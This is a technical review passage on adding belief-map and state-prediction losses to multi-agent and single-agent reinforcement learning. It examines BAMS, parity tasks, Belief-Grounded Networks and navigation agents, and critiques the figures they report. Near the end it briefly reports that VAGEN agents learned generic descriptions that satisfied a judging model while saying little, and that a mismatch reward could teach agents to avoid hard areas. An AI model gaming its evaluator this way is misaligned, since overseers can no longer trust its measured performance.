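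Fitting a stronger decoder to the same memory can show how much of the error comes from the decoder. Researchers can estimate how much comes from what the history doesn't reveal by training a separate network to predict the map directly from the histories. This gives an upper estimate, because that network may be imperfect too. In the small mazes of Pasukonis and colleagues, the decoded maps became almost fully accurate once the memory was also trained to reduce the map error. So the agent's walks had revealed almost the entire layout, and most of the earlier error came from the memory or the decoder.

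Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built tasks in which the history fully determines the hidden state. In one, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and it earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A recurrent network trained directly on this state got it right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. But when a weak reinforcement learning algorithm trained the same kind of network on reward alone, a linear decoder did only about one percentage point better than always guessing the more common answer. An agent that has seen every symbol could always work out the hidden state, so the decoder's errors must come from the network's memory or from the limits of a linear decoder.

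### What separate cells and averages leave out

A map with a separate probability for each cell doesn't show how the cells are related. Suppose cells A and B both have the value 0.5. There may be one target in either A or B, two targets that are always present or absent together, or an independent 50% chance of a target in each cell. The decoded map is the same in all three cases, so a person may mistake a single target for two targets that each have a 50% chance of being present.

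The difference matters once the agent looks at A and finds it empty. The target is then certainly in B in the first case and certainly not in B in the second. In the third, the chance is still 0.5. The memory may well hold how A and B are related even though the map can't show it. Training on later steps encourages this, because the correct value for B after the agent has looked at A depends on that relation.

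For a single target, the decoder can output one set of probabilities that adds up to 1 across all cells, which shows that there is only one target. With several objects, it needs something like the samples of Moreno and colleagues. If a ghost is in one of two corridors, each sample can show it in one or the other, so a person looking at several samples can see both possibilities. Moreno and colleagues used a simpler decoder in their second task. A rolling robot had to visit up to four numbered tiles in an order it only partly knew, and the decoder gave separate probabilities for each place in the order. Consecutive tiles in the order were always neighbors, but separate probabilities can't express this when both numbers are unknown.

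Averaging causes a different problem when the map holds quantities such as heights. If a 20-centimeter step could begin at any of several nearby points, the average height rises gradually across them. The decoded map then blurs the stair edge into a ramp, which matches none of the terrains the agent might be facing. Bishop notes that the average of several correct values need not be correct. A decoder that outputs the prey's coordinates has the same problem, because the average of two possible places may be a cell the agent has already searched.

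Huang and colleagues' predictions probably show averaging. They drew each teammate's expected movement as an arrow, and the arrows were shorter when an agent had received no recent messages and longer once news of the prey arrived. They interpret the length as a sign of certainty. Training on squared error would produce this effect without a separate measure of certainty, because arrows pointing in different directions average to a short one. But a short arrow could also mean that the agent is sure its teammate will stay put.

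Bishop proposes having the network output several possible values, each with its own probability and spread. For the step, such a decoder could give one cell a 50 percent chance each of being at ground level or 20 centimeters higher, instead of predicting a height of 10 centimeters. But if it does this for each cell separately, the output still doesn't show which cells rise together.

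## Training agents and decoder together: a predator and prey game

BAMS (belief-map assisted multi-agent system) is Luo and colleagues' jointly trained system for the search game. In a team, a map loss can affect more than one agent's memory, because much of what an agent knows about the world comes from its teammates. Each agent has to store what it sees, decide when to tell the others, and pick out what matters from their messages.

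### One step of an agent

An agent receives its view of the 3 by 3 block around it as a grid the size of the whole world, with one channel for each kind of content. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the grid, condenses this input into a list of features.

The agent also receives the messages that its teammates sent one step earlier. A message is a copy of the sender's whole hidden state, all 64 numbers. The receiver combines the messages by attention, a method for giving more weight to the relevant ones. One linear layer turns the receiver's own hidden state into a query $q_i$ of 16 numbers. Two others turn each message into a key $k_j$ of 16 numbers and a value $v_j$ of 64. The weight of message $j$ and the combined message $c_i$ are

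$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is a constant that keeps the products in a moderate range. An agent that is still searching could learn a query that closely matches the key of a teammate that has found the prey, so that this teammate's message gets most of the weight.

A recurrent network then combines the features of the view, the combined message and the old memory into a new hidden state. A single layer turns this hidden state into probabilities for the five moves and for sending a message or staying silent, and the agent samples both choices from them. If it stays silent, its teammates receive zeros. Another layer, the critic, estimates the future reward from the same hidden state.

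*Efficient and Fair Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles* (Qiu, 2023), the final report on a grant that supported the work, includes an earlier draft of the paper that describes the decoder in more detail. The decoder has a linear layer followed by two transposed convolutional layers. A transposed convolution spreads each input number over a patch of the output, so it can build a large grid from a small one. All agents share the same weights and differ only in what they have seen and received.

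### What each part of the loss trains

The loss for each agent is $\alpha L_{\text{map}} + \beta L_{\text{RL}}$, with

$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_t \text{MSE}(G_t, b_t), \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = \sum_t \big(r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big)^2.$$

$G_t$ is the ground-truth map, $b_t$ is the decoded map, and MSE is their mean squared difference. $V$ is the critic's estimate, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. The bracket in $L_{\text{RL}}$ compares the critic's estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. The same difference trains the layer that picks actions, through a separate update. If a step went better than the critic estimated, this update makes the agent more likely to repeat its move and its decision about sending.

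The map error trains the decoder and, through the hidden state, the recurrent network, the attention layers and the network that processes the view. Reward also trains the last three, along with the critic and the action layer, which the map error doesn't reach. The decoder learns only from the map error.

The map loss therefore never rewards an action. An agent that walks into an unexplored corner will know more of the map afterwards, but the map loss treats what the agent saw as fixed and only changes how the network stores it. It doesn't reward sending messages either. The choice to send is a random draw that the gradient can't pass through, so a message that improves a teammate's map makes sending more likely only if it also leads to more reward. The map loss can still change what agents do, because shifting the hidden state by $\delta$ shifts the scores of the possible actions by $W\delta$,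 where $W$ holds the weights of the action layer. Reward training then continues with the changed memory.

Luo and colleagues don't state whether the gradient from one agent's map error also reaches the other agents. An agent's map may be wrong because a message left something out. Since the message is the sender's hidden state, the gradient could continue through the key and value layers into the sender's memory and train it to hold what the receiver needed. An implementation could also stop the gradient at the message. The better communication that Luo and colleagues credit to the map loss could arise even then, because the agents share their weights and each sender's own map loss already trains it to keep what it has seen in a form that the common decoder can read.

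The same decoder can also read messages, because a message is a copy of the sender's hidden state. It gives the sender's map from one step ago. Qiu lists encryption as a benefit, arguing that nobody can decode the messages without the trained model. This protection is much weaker than real encryption, because an eavesdropper who recorded enough messages along with the true positions could fit a new decoder to them, as researchers do with a frozen agent.

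Luo and colleagues don't give values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ or report testing different ones. The weight may matter a lot, as it did for the predictive decoders of Venkatraman and colleagues.

### What counts as the true map

In the draft in Qiu's report, the ground-truth map marks a cell as explored once any agent has seen it. Until then, all the cell's other channels are zero, even if the prey is there. The published paper mentions only a central controller that tracks all the agents and generates the map, so it is unclear whether it kept this rule.

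The rule would train the decoder to show what the team has found so far, not the state of the world. The best value for a cell in the prey grid would be the probability that the prey is there and some agent has already seen it. If, given an agent's memory, there is a 20 percent chance that a cell holds the prey and, independently, a 50 percent chance that a teammate has seen the cell, the correct output is 10 percent. A dark prey grid would mean that the team has probably not found the prey yet. To find where the prey could still be, a reader would have to check the unexplored cells in another channel.

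Such a target suits a team. An agent can get a perfect score if its teammates tell it everything they have seen, but no agent could predict a prey that no one has found. With this target, more of the map error comes from poor communication or poor memory, which training can improve.

### Results with and without the decoder

Luo and colleagues measured the average number of steps until every agent had reached a stationary prey. They compared BAMS with the same system trained without the decoder and with three other methods. Two are earlier systems: TarMAC, which also uses attention to weigh messages, and one that averages incoming messages. The third is a hand-written rule under which agents sweep the grid row by row, and any agent that sees the prey tells everyone. The table gives the average steps and, in brackets, the share of steps on which an agent sent a message.

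| | 3 agents, 7 by 7 grid | 5 agents, 12 by 12 grid | 10 agents, 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 14.56 | 33.24 | 68.90 |
| Averaged messages | 12.48 (60%) | 32.90 (39%) | 73.82 (60%) |
| TarMAC | 8.79 (99%) | 22.59 (91%) | 60.72 (76%) |
| BAMS without the decoder | 12.39 (32%) | 29.80 (4%) | 71.76 (35%) |
| BAMS | 8.17 (100%) | 21.64 (27%) | 56.46 (5%) |
| Step limit | 20 | 40 | 80 |

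Adding the decoder cut the number of steps by 34, 27 and 21 percent on the three grids, or about 28 percent on average. The advantage over TarMAC was only about 6 percent.

These two comparisons differ so much because the version without the decoder did much worse than TarMAC. Qiu's report lists the same figures for that version as "modified TarMAC". Luo and colleagues had found an error in TarMAC's code that let messages through even when every agent had chosen to block them. They fixed this and moved the block to the sender. On the middle grid, the agents with this fix sent messages on only 4 percent of steps and took 29.80 steps instead of 22.59. The map loss more than made up for that. The 28 percent gain is therefore measured against agents that often sent nothing, and the 6 percent gain against agents that sent messages most of the time. Forcing the version without the decoder to send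 on every step would show how much of its deficit came from not sending messages, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

More frequent messages can't be the whole explanation. On the largest grid, the agents with the decoder sent far fewer messages than those without it and still finished sooner. Luo and colleagues also trained agents on a 12 by 12 grid with 20 obstacles and tested them with 10, 20 and 30. Agents with and without the decoder sent messages on 5 to 8 percent of steps. Those with the decoder finished in 31.80, 36.51 and 41.42 steps, compared with 39.43, 44.78 and 46.92 for those without it, or 16.5 percent fewer steps on average. In this setting the map loss must have improved something other than how often agents send messages, such as what they remember or how well they use a message.

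According to the paper's abstract, BAMS agents finished with 34.62 percent fewer steps on average, but none of the comparisons in the paper's tables gives that number. In the earlier draft, 34.62 percent is the gain over the modified TarMAC in a more complicated environment, but the draft's table gives 27 percent for the middle grid and 21 percent for the largest. The draft's headline figure was 27.5 percent, which matches the average over the three grids.

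The other main result is that the decoder cut training epochs by 66 percent, again compared with the version without it. Faster learning is plausible because the map error is available at every step, while reward is rarer and less direct. But Luo and colleagues don't define when training counts as converged, and the system with averaged messages converged fastest but performed worst.

They also give no spread across training runs. Huang and colleagues, who include several of the same people, later listed BAMS at 21.64 steps on the middle grid, with a standard deviation of 4.26 over five runs. BAMS's original lead of about one step over TarMAC is well within that spread. Its eight-step lead over the version without the decoder is nearly twice the spread, so it is more convincing, although nobody has published the spread for that version.

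TarMAC is an unstable baseline. With the same grid size and number of agents, it averaged 22.59 steps in the original paper, 34.59 in the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, and 39.15 in the 2026 version, almost the limit of 40. BAMS needed between 4 and 45 percent fewer steps than TarMAC, depending on which figure is used. Neither later version explains the change, but the group may have fixed the leak in TarMAC for the later runs.

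The average number of steps also hides failures. A game that runs out of time counts as the maximum number of steps, so an average of 71.76 with a limit of 80 may include many games in which some agents never found the prey. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the agents succeeded.

### Larger teams and a prey that runs away

Luo and colleagues trained the agents in teams of five on the 12 by 12 grid, then changed the team size to test whether the agents could cope.

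| Number of agents | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 33.36 | 27.40 | 25.94 | 20.47 | 15.56 |
| TarMAC | 23.03 | 22.59 | 23.67 | 24.55 | 24.79 |
| BAMS without the decoder | 28.53 | 29.80 | 32.55 | 33.77 | 34.82 |
| BAMS | 23.04 | 21.64 | 19.32 | 18.76 | 18.88 |

Adding agents helped BAMS up to a team size of about ten, but slowed down the version without the decoder. In a team of 15, the agents without the decoder sent about one message per step in total, while the BAMS agents sent four or five. These rates don't fit very well with Luo and colleagues' explanation, which is that agents trained without the map have trouble finding the useful information among a growing number of messages. A simpler explanation is that the game ends only when the last agent reaches the prey. If agents rarely tell each other where it is, each has to find it alone, and the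 slowest of 15 searches will usually take longer than the slowest of five.

With 15 agents, the hand-written rule beat every trained system. For five agents, this table lists 27.40 steps for the rule, while the earlier table lists 33.24 for what appears to be the same game. The other systems have the same figures in both tables. If 27.40 is right, the rule also beats the version without the decoder with five agents.

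In another experiment, the prey could see and move like the agents, and it ran to the neighboring cell farthest from any agents it saw. The game ended as soon as one agent caught it. BAMS agents trained from scratch took 32.47 steps on average, while agents pre-trained on a stationary prey and then trained on the moving one took 14.76. Qiu reports slightly different averages, and also that agents trained from scratch caught the prey in 31 percent of games, compared with 85 percent for pre-trained agents. Much of the difference in average steps therefore comes from how often the agents caught the prey at all.

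Luo and colleagues suggest that finding the prey and chasing it are different goals, and that it is hard to learn how to communicate and represent the world for both at once. Agents trained from scratch sent messages on 94 percent of steps, and pre-trained agents on 1 percent. All of them had the decoder, so the experiment shows the value of pre-training but not of the map. It also shows that a map loss isn't enough to make a harder game learnable from scratch.

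### The published maps

By step 3 of the game with the published maps, more than news of the prey had clearly passed from one agent's memory to another's. The paper identifies the agents by color. The gray and green agents had both sent messages, and all five explored grids were bright on the right side and in the center, where these two had been. The green and orange agents had just seen each other, and each appeared in the other's grid of agent positions. These details fit what each agent could have known.

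The prey grids from the first step are harder to explain, because every agent's grid placed the prey near that agent. Luo and colleagues describe this as optimism, but the game places the prey at random, so an agent that sees only empty cells around it has no reason to expect the prey nearby. A well-calibrated map would spread the probability over all the cells the agent hasn't seen. One possible cause is the training data. An agent that reaches the prey stays there until the game ends, so in many training examples the prey is right next to the agent. A decoder that can't fully distinguish the start of a game from its end would then tend to place the prey near the agent.

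Luo and colleagues also point out that the blue and yellow agents had sent no messages, yet the other agents' explored grids were faintly bright on the left and at the bottom, as if they expected someone to be exploring there. The paper takes this as a sign of mutual understanding without communication. Training on squared error would produce the same faint shading without any such understanding. An agent sees nine cells at first and up to three new ones with each move, so by step 3 two silent agents may have seen about 30 cells between them. If the receiver has no information about which 30, its best guess is a low value for every cell it doesn't already know about.

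Luo and colleagues report no number for how well the decoded maps match the true ones, though one would help to settle such questions. They don't compare the maps with a constant map or with maps decoded from agents trained without the decoder. Those agents may have stored the same information in a form that nobody tried to read. Luo and colleagues also say the map can help explain an agent's decisions, but they report no intervention to test this.

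### Later versions from the same group

BAMS needs a world made of cells, while the movement and reward predictions of Huang and colleagues also work in a football game. Three attackers scored in 83.6 percent of attempts with these predictions and in 8.4 percent without them. The predictions made each training epoch about 8 percent longer. Agents trained with them learned more slowly at first but later overtook the other systems. Huang and colleagues attribute the slow start to having to learn the predictions and the game together.

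In the search game, the 2026 version's decoder gives positions and movements as plain numbers, and obstacles and explored cells as a grid. Huang and colleagues also tested it on a road crossing, where cars see one cell ahead, and on a warehouse where robots fetch shelves. In the warehouse, reward comes only after a long series of correct actions, so the agents first imitated a hand-written teacher for 6,000 epochs. After the imitation stopped, TarMAC's reward fell almost to zero and ended at 0.04. The reward for agents with the decoder dropped somewhat, then recovered and ended at 14.11, higher than the teacher's.

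Huang and colleagues tested two ways of communicating. In one, every agent broadcasts to all the others. In the other, messages travel along a network of links and may take several steps to arrive. In the search game without obstacles, the broadcasting agents with the decoder needed 17.65 steps, 21.5 fewer than TarMAC's 39.15. The linked agents with the decoder needed 18.87, only 6.5 fewer than the 25.39 taken by MAGIC, an earlier system for linked agents. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents benefit more from the extra training when they have up-to-date information. However, TarMAC was much slower than MAGIC to begin with, which left more room for improvement under broadcasting, and the two kinds of team with the decoder ended up with similar results.

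The 2026 version also measures the decoder's error, which the BAMS paper doesn't. Agents with lower error finished the search game faster, and the same pattern held at the road crossing and in football. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the extra training helps. But each data point for the search game is one episode from training, and both the map and the play improve as training goes on, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing agents at the same stage of training would avoid this problem.

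In one example with a moving prey, an agent that had no information about the prey placed it in the unexplored part of the grid, which makes more sense than the nearby guesses of BAMS. Huang and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis that drives exploration. A simpler explanation is that the decoder outputs the prey's position as coordinates and is trained on squared error, so its best output is the average of the possible positions. That average moves toward the unexplored side as the agents search the other side. After a teammate saw the prey and broadcast this information, the estimate shifted toward the true position and closely matched it by step 7.

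### How much of the map comes from messages

A map decoded from one agent in a team combines what that agent observed with what its teammates told it. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training a decoder to reconstruct the full state of a game from one agent's history, with and without the messages it received. For each part of the state, such as an enemy's position, they counted how often the squared error stayed below a threshold. The difference between the two counts measures what the messages add. They also checked how much the result varied between agents, because a team's average can be good even when one agent has almost no information.

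One of their tests is a battle in the video game StarCraft II in which one unit can see the enemy and the others must learn the enemy's position to attack together. After two million training steps, some units in several earlier systems still had poor estimates of that position. Sharing every agent's observations with everyone didn't solve the problem either. Bae and colleagues blame redundant information, which makes it harder to pick out what is useful. So even when an agent receives all the facts, it may not be possible to read them back accurately.

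In their own method, a language model writes the code that composes the messages, then revises it twice, first to make the reconstructions more accurate and then to make them more equal across agents. During reinforcement learning, a decoder learns to reconstruct the state and to predict which parts of its reconstruction are within the threshold. A person reading the output would get an estimate of which parts to trust, which a BAMS map doesn't provide.

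The same measurement would be easy in BAMS. Replacing all incoming messages with zeros and decoding the memory again would show which parts of the map depend on teammates' messages. For example, the faint shading for the blue and yellow agents should remain if it comes only from what usually happens in the game.

Another approach makes messages readable by design, without training a decoder. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each object, property and value has its own long random vector. The sender uses one operation to bind vectors that belong together, such as "enemy", "health" and "low", and another to merge the results into a single message. Reversing the binding for "enemy" and "health" leaves a noisy vector, and the closest match in the list of values is the enemy's health. This needs no ground truth, because the meaning of every vector is fixed in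 advance.

In Song and colleagues' method, each message contains what the sender currently sees and its last few actions. Each agent also has a learned summary of its own history, which the method doesn't make readable. In BAMS, the message is the sender's memory, so a teammate can learn from it about something the sender saw many steps ago, and making it readable requires a trained decoder.

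## Comparing map supervision with reward alone

The agents in the search game finished sooner when Luo and colleagues added a map loss to the reward. The map loss and the reward both change what the agent stores in memory, but they give the training procedure very different information.

A cross-entropy map loss pushes each cell's score toward the true value, with a larger push when the decoder's output is further off. A 12 by 12 grid with three channels yields 432 such corrections at every step.

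A reward is a single number that shows only whether things went better or worse than the critic estimated, not which action was at fault or which fact was missing from the memory. If an episode brings no reward and the critic predicted none, training on reward changes nothing, but the map loss still produces corrections.

Delay further weakens the learning signal from reward. In Allchin's parity task, where the agent tries to end with an even number of 1s, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent chose before it. Allchin proved that, for a policy that doesn't react to later symbols, the upper limit on the average learning signal for an early choice halves with every later step. After ten steps, the limit is about a thousandth of its original value. A loss on predicting at every step whether the count is even or odd has no such delay.

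This matters more on harder tasks. Allchin trained agents to steer a sequence of binary digits towards a number divisible by $k$, which for most $k$ requires tracking the remainder. The table shows their success rate as a share of the best possible rate, averaged over five training runs, and how much it changed when the agents also learned to predict the true hidden state.

| $k$ | Reward alone | Change from predicting the true state |
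|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

For $k=2$ only the last digit matters, and reward alone was enough. Allchin also tried giving a reward at every step, based on how the agent's chances had changed. The simulator calculated those chances from the true state. On parity and $k=3$, this reward made the state about as easy to decode as the state-prediction loss did. So in these small tasks, frequent feedback may account for much of the benefit, even when the network isn't trained to report the state.

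Reward has the advantage of depending only on what matters for the task, while a map loss depends on whatever the designer chose to include in the map. On the 12 by 12 grid, a prey channel that is blank everywhere has a mean squared error of 1/144, or 0.007, because it is wrong about only one cell. An "explored" channel that shows 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25, which is 36 times as large. Unless the designer reweights the channels, training may mostly improve the explored channel, although the agents are looking for the prey.

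### Belief-Grounded Networks

Nguyen and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of ways to use privileged information. In their design, the Belief-Grounded Network, the policy and critic were separate recurrent networks. Each had an extra output that predicted the exact belief state, and they added the cross-entropy of that prediction to the ordinary loss. They compared this design with agents that received the privileged information as an input, and trained every agent ten times from different random starts.

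Four of their tasks are classic test problems. In Hallway and Hallway-2, a robot with very unreliable movement and sensing must reach a fixed goal from a random start. In RockSample[n,k], a rover on an n by n grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. It can check a rock from a distance, but its sensor is less reliable for rocks farther away. The table gives the average returns.

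| | Hallway | Hallway-2 | RockSample[4,4] | RockSample[5,5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7.79 | 6.23 |
| Critic receives the true state | 0.46 | 0.26 | 6.73 | 6.52 |
| Critic receives the exact belief | 0.48 | 0.29 | 6.10 | 6.53 |
| Policy and critic receive the exact belief | 0.53 | 0.36 | 13.94 | 15.22 |
| Policy and critic learn to predict the belief | 0.54 | 0.35 | 14.14 | 14.71 |
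| Planner that uses the exact belief | 0.53 | 0.35 | 17.75 | 19.20 |

Learning to predict the belief raised the return from 0.10 to 0.35 in Hallway-2 and from 6.23 to 14.71 in RockSample[5,5]. In Hallway, reward alone was already close to the planner, so there was little to gain. Giving the privileged information only to the critic helped in Hallway-2 but hardly at all elsewhere. In RockSample, the weaker rovers may have learned little more than to drive to the exit, which alone earns 10 before discounting.

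Predicting the belief and receiving it as an input worked about equally well in these four problems, but the results differed in three tasks where a robot finger finds objects by touch. The finger can be soft, to glide over objects, or stiff, to push and grip them. In the first task, the robot must grasp the top plate of a stack of unknown height. In the second, it must push the right-hand one of two bumps without disturbing the other. In the third, it must touch two bumps on a 4 by 4 grid and then grasp the larger one. The only reward is 1 for success, and a wrong grasp or push ends the episode.

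Only the agents that learned to predict the belief reached a perfect success rate in all three tasks. Those that received the exact belief did significantly worse, and the rest did worse still. The trained policies succeeded every time on a physical robot arm without further training. In the two-bump task, when the finger felt one bump and then reached the end of its range, it moved softly back past that bump, stiffened and pushed the bump to the right. The policy had evidently learned that a bump with nothing to its right must be the target.

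The agent that received the exact belief could still fail because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, it had nothing to learn from until it happened to succeed. It had the facts but still needed reward to learn how to use them. The other agent could improve its internal features by predicting the belief throughout the early episodes that brought no reward, so it could make better use of the first successes.

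Rare reward can't be the whole explanation, though. Hallway and Hallway-2 also give a reward only when the robot reaches the goal, yet the agent with the belief as input did as well as any other agent on them. A robot wandering through a hallway may reach the goal by chance fairly often, whereas in the touch tasks a wrong move ends the attempt. How often an untrained agent succeeds may therefore matter more than how many steps carry a reward.

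In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of the information from that of the training signal by taking the agent that received the belief and training it to predict the belief as well. The prediction task could not add any information, because the answer was already in the agent's input, yet it closed about half of the gap to the best agent in the touch tasks. At least that half must have come from how the loss shaped the network's features. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other half remains because a long list of probabilities, one for each state, is a poor format to learn from, and a recurrent network can build a more convenient one from the observations.

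Designers who can compute the belief in a simulator may thus get more from it as a target than as an input.

### Depth prediction and spatial questions

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) had reported a similar effect in agents trained to find goals in 3D mazes from color images. A decoder predicted a coarse depth image of 4 by 16 pixels, with each pixel's distance assigned to one of eight bands. Another output predicted whether the agent had been in its current location before. The depth image contains much less than a map because it covers only what is in front of the agent.

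Predicting depth worked better than receiving exact depth as an input, and the benefit depended on where the decoder was attached. Mirowski and colleagues measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger for agents that learn fast and score well. In two mazes where the goal moved between episodes, the area was 45.5 and 37.0 without depth prediction, 57.6 and 66.0 when the decoder read from the layers that process the image, and 71.1 and 82.1 when it read from the recurrent memory. In two mazes with fixed goals, the two positions gave almost the same result, so a loss on the memory had an extra benefit where the agent had to remember something new in each episode. When the agent predicted depth from both positions and also predicted whether it was revisiting a place, the figures for the moving-goal mazes fell slightly, to 64.2 and 78.5.

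Mirowski and colleagues also fitted a linear decoder for position without letting it change the agent. In the larger maze with a moving goal, the decoder was right 72.4 percent of the time for the agent with depth prediction on its memory and 33.4 percent for a simpler recurrent agent. Training the simpler agent for twice as long raised the decoder's accuracy to 64.1 percent. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that the depth prediction loss does more than speed up learning. But the better agent also had a second recurrent layer and received its own velocity, which makes position easier to track, so the difference can't all be attributed to depth prediction.

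In an I-shaped maze with a goal hidden in one of four arms, the decoder had more trouble locating the agents with better scores. An agent trained to predict depth and revisits scored 266 on average, against 244 for the simple recurrent agent, but the decoder found its position only 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for the simple agent. Diagonally opposite arms require the same turns, so Mirowski and colleagues suspect that the agent could follow the better policy without telling all the places apart. An auxiliary loss can improve an agent without making every spatial fact easier to read, so a designer who wants to read a particular fact should make it a training target.

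In *Teaching Agents how to Map*, Marza, Matignon and colleagues (2021) chose training targets that fit the task more closely. Their agents had to visit three colored cylinders in a given order inside scanned buildings. An agent often passes a cylinder before it needs to visit it, so remembering the location saves time. Three outputs used the agent's memory to predict whether the cylinder it was looking for had already been in view, its direction (in 12 classes) and its distance (in 36). The table shows how often agents with a built-in spatial memory found all three cylinders in validation buildings.

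| Extra predictions | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 |
| Already seen | 22.4 |
| Distance | 27.3 |
| Direction | 40.2 |
| Direction and distance | 44.3 |
| All three | 49.2 |

Direction alone produced most of the improvement. Information about whether the target had been in view added almost nothing by itself and about five points when combined with the other components, although results varied by several points between training runs.

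In the test buildings, training on three simple questions raised the success rate of an agent with only an ordinary recurrent memory from 16.7 to 43.0 percent. An agent with built-in spatial memory but no extra losses reached 25.9 percent, and one with both reached 57.7 percent. Marza and colleagues later found a bug in the benchmark that had affected their training targets. The corrected figure, apparently for this best agent, is 52.3 percent, which leaves the order of the methods unchanged.

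Another of their agents received a true map of every object it had seen so far, and the extra losses raised its success rate from 32.8 to 44.0 percent. As in the touch tasks, the agent already had the information, and the losses seem to have helped the agent use it.

### When the extra loss does nothing or harm

The benefits depend on the agent having hidden information to predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this directly in a predator-prey game. Two methods with auxiliary supervision about the opponents beat the baseline when the opponents' positions and velocities were hidden, but not when the agent could observe them.

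*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) reports that an auxiliary loss hurt performance. Four agents played a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or placing a furnace. The loss trained them to predict the other players' future positions and inventories. Agents with this loss did worse on almost every achievement than agents without it. Performance dropped significantly when the agents also had to predict their own surroundings after the next move, and Ye and colleagues left that target out of their later experiments.

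The agents learned to make the predictions reasonably well. In the published examples, an agent roughly anticipated how the terrain in view would shift as it moved, and where another player would go. But most of an agent's next view can be predicted from its current one, so predicting it requires little memory. The agents also rarely stayed within sight of each other, so they had few chances to learn from predicting other players. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that the loss is useful. Allchin found the same with a loss for predicting the symbol at the current step. On the two simple counting tasks, this loss did not help and could lower the reward.

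How an extra loss can do harm is visible in a single training step. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the reward loss with respect to the shared weights and $g_M$ the gradient of the map loss. A step of size $\eta$ on the combined loss changes the reward loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{reward}} \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_R\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_R\cdot g_M\big).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product $g_R\cdot g_M$ is positive and the map loss speeds up learning of the task. If they conflict, the product is negative and the map loss interferes with that learning. Suppose $g_R$ has length 1, $g_M$ has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2. The product is then −0.6. With $\lambda=1$, the step makes 40 percent of the progress that reward alone would have made. With $\lambda=2$, it makes the agent slightly worse at the task.

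The best weight can also change during training. Early on, reward may give almost no gradient, so even a loosely related map loss helps. Later, the same loss may make the memory less useful to the policy. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found similar variation between tasks. Its loss for predicting the network's own next internal features was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that this loss preserves information when the reward is uninformative, but interferes when the reward is already informative. One remedy is to drop the loss near the end of training. Marza and colleagues won a 2021 navigation competition with an agent trained for 80 million steps with the extra losses and then for 20 million on reward alone.

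The scale of the targets affects how a network uses its limited capacity. *NASDAQ* (2026) examined agents trained to reconstruct their observations and found that a few quantities with a wide range of values caused most of the error and dominated the gradient. This biased the network against encoding quantities with a small range. A map that mixes heights in centimeters with cells marked 0 or 1 would have this problem, and rescaling each channel before training is a simple precaution.

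Some targets can't be inferred. If nothing in the agent's history reveals whether a closed box is full, the decoder's best prediction is the overall share of boxes that are full. Once it predicts that share, further examples of such boxes only add noise to the memory's training. If training reuses the same few worlds, the network can also learn to recognize each world and recall what was in its boxes, which doesn't help in a new world.

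In practice it is hard to tell whether a target is impossible to predict or just difficult. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes networks trained to predict the full state of simulated walking bodies from up to five recent observations. Considerable error remained even late in an episode, which could have come from real ambiguity, too little data, too small a network or the short history. Predictions of the right action were also clearly inaccurate, so the state errors probably included details that matter for walking.

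Marza and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting errors in direction and distance only after the target had been in view. The draft version of Luo and colleagues' system similarly hid the contents of unexplored cells in the true map. However, such a loss never trains the agent to make educated guesses about places it hasn't seen.

### Paying the agent for an accurate belief

All the losses above train on the gradient of the mismatch, so they never reward an action directly. A designer can instead subtract the mismatch from the reward. Training then favors actions that lead to a better map, including looking in useful places. In the earlier example with a target in one of eight cells, such a reward could reduce the error from the four unseen cells by training the agent to look at them.

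The same reward could also teach the agent to avoid anything hard to predict. If the map covers only the next few meters, the agent can keep its error low by staying in an empty room. Designers who use the mismatch as a reward therefore need to check where the agent goes as well as how good its map becomes.

Agents built on language models usually need the reward version because they state their beliefs in words, and sampling words blocks the gradient, as the choice to send a message does in the search game. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to describe the current state and predict the next one before each action. Another language model compared both statements with the true state, and the agent received a reward for accuracy.

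Just requiring the descriptions raised the average score over five kinds of task from 0.67, with free-form reasoning, to 0.76. Adding the accuracy reward and a method that assigns credit to individual turns raised it to 0.82. Most of the second gain came from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where success rose from 0.61 to 0.79. The Sokoban image shows the whole puzzle, so the agent probably got better at seeing the state, not at remembering it. In training curves for the separate parts, the accuracy reward consistently helped on its own. But some agents learned generic descriptions that satisfied the judging model while saying little about the situation. Comparing a map cell by cell with the truth doesn't carry this risk in the same form.

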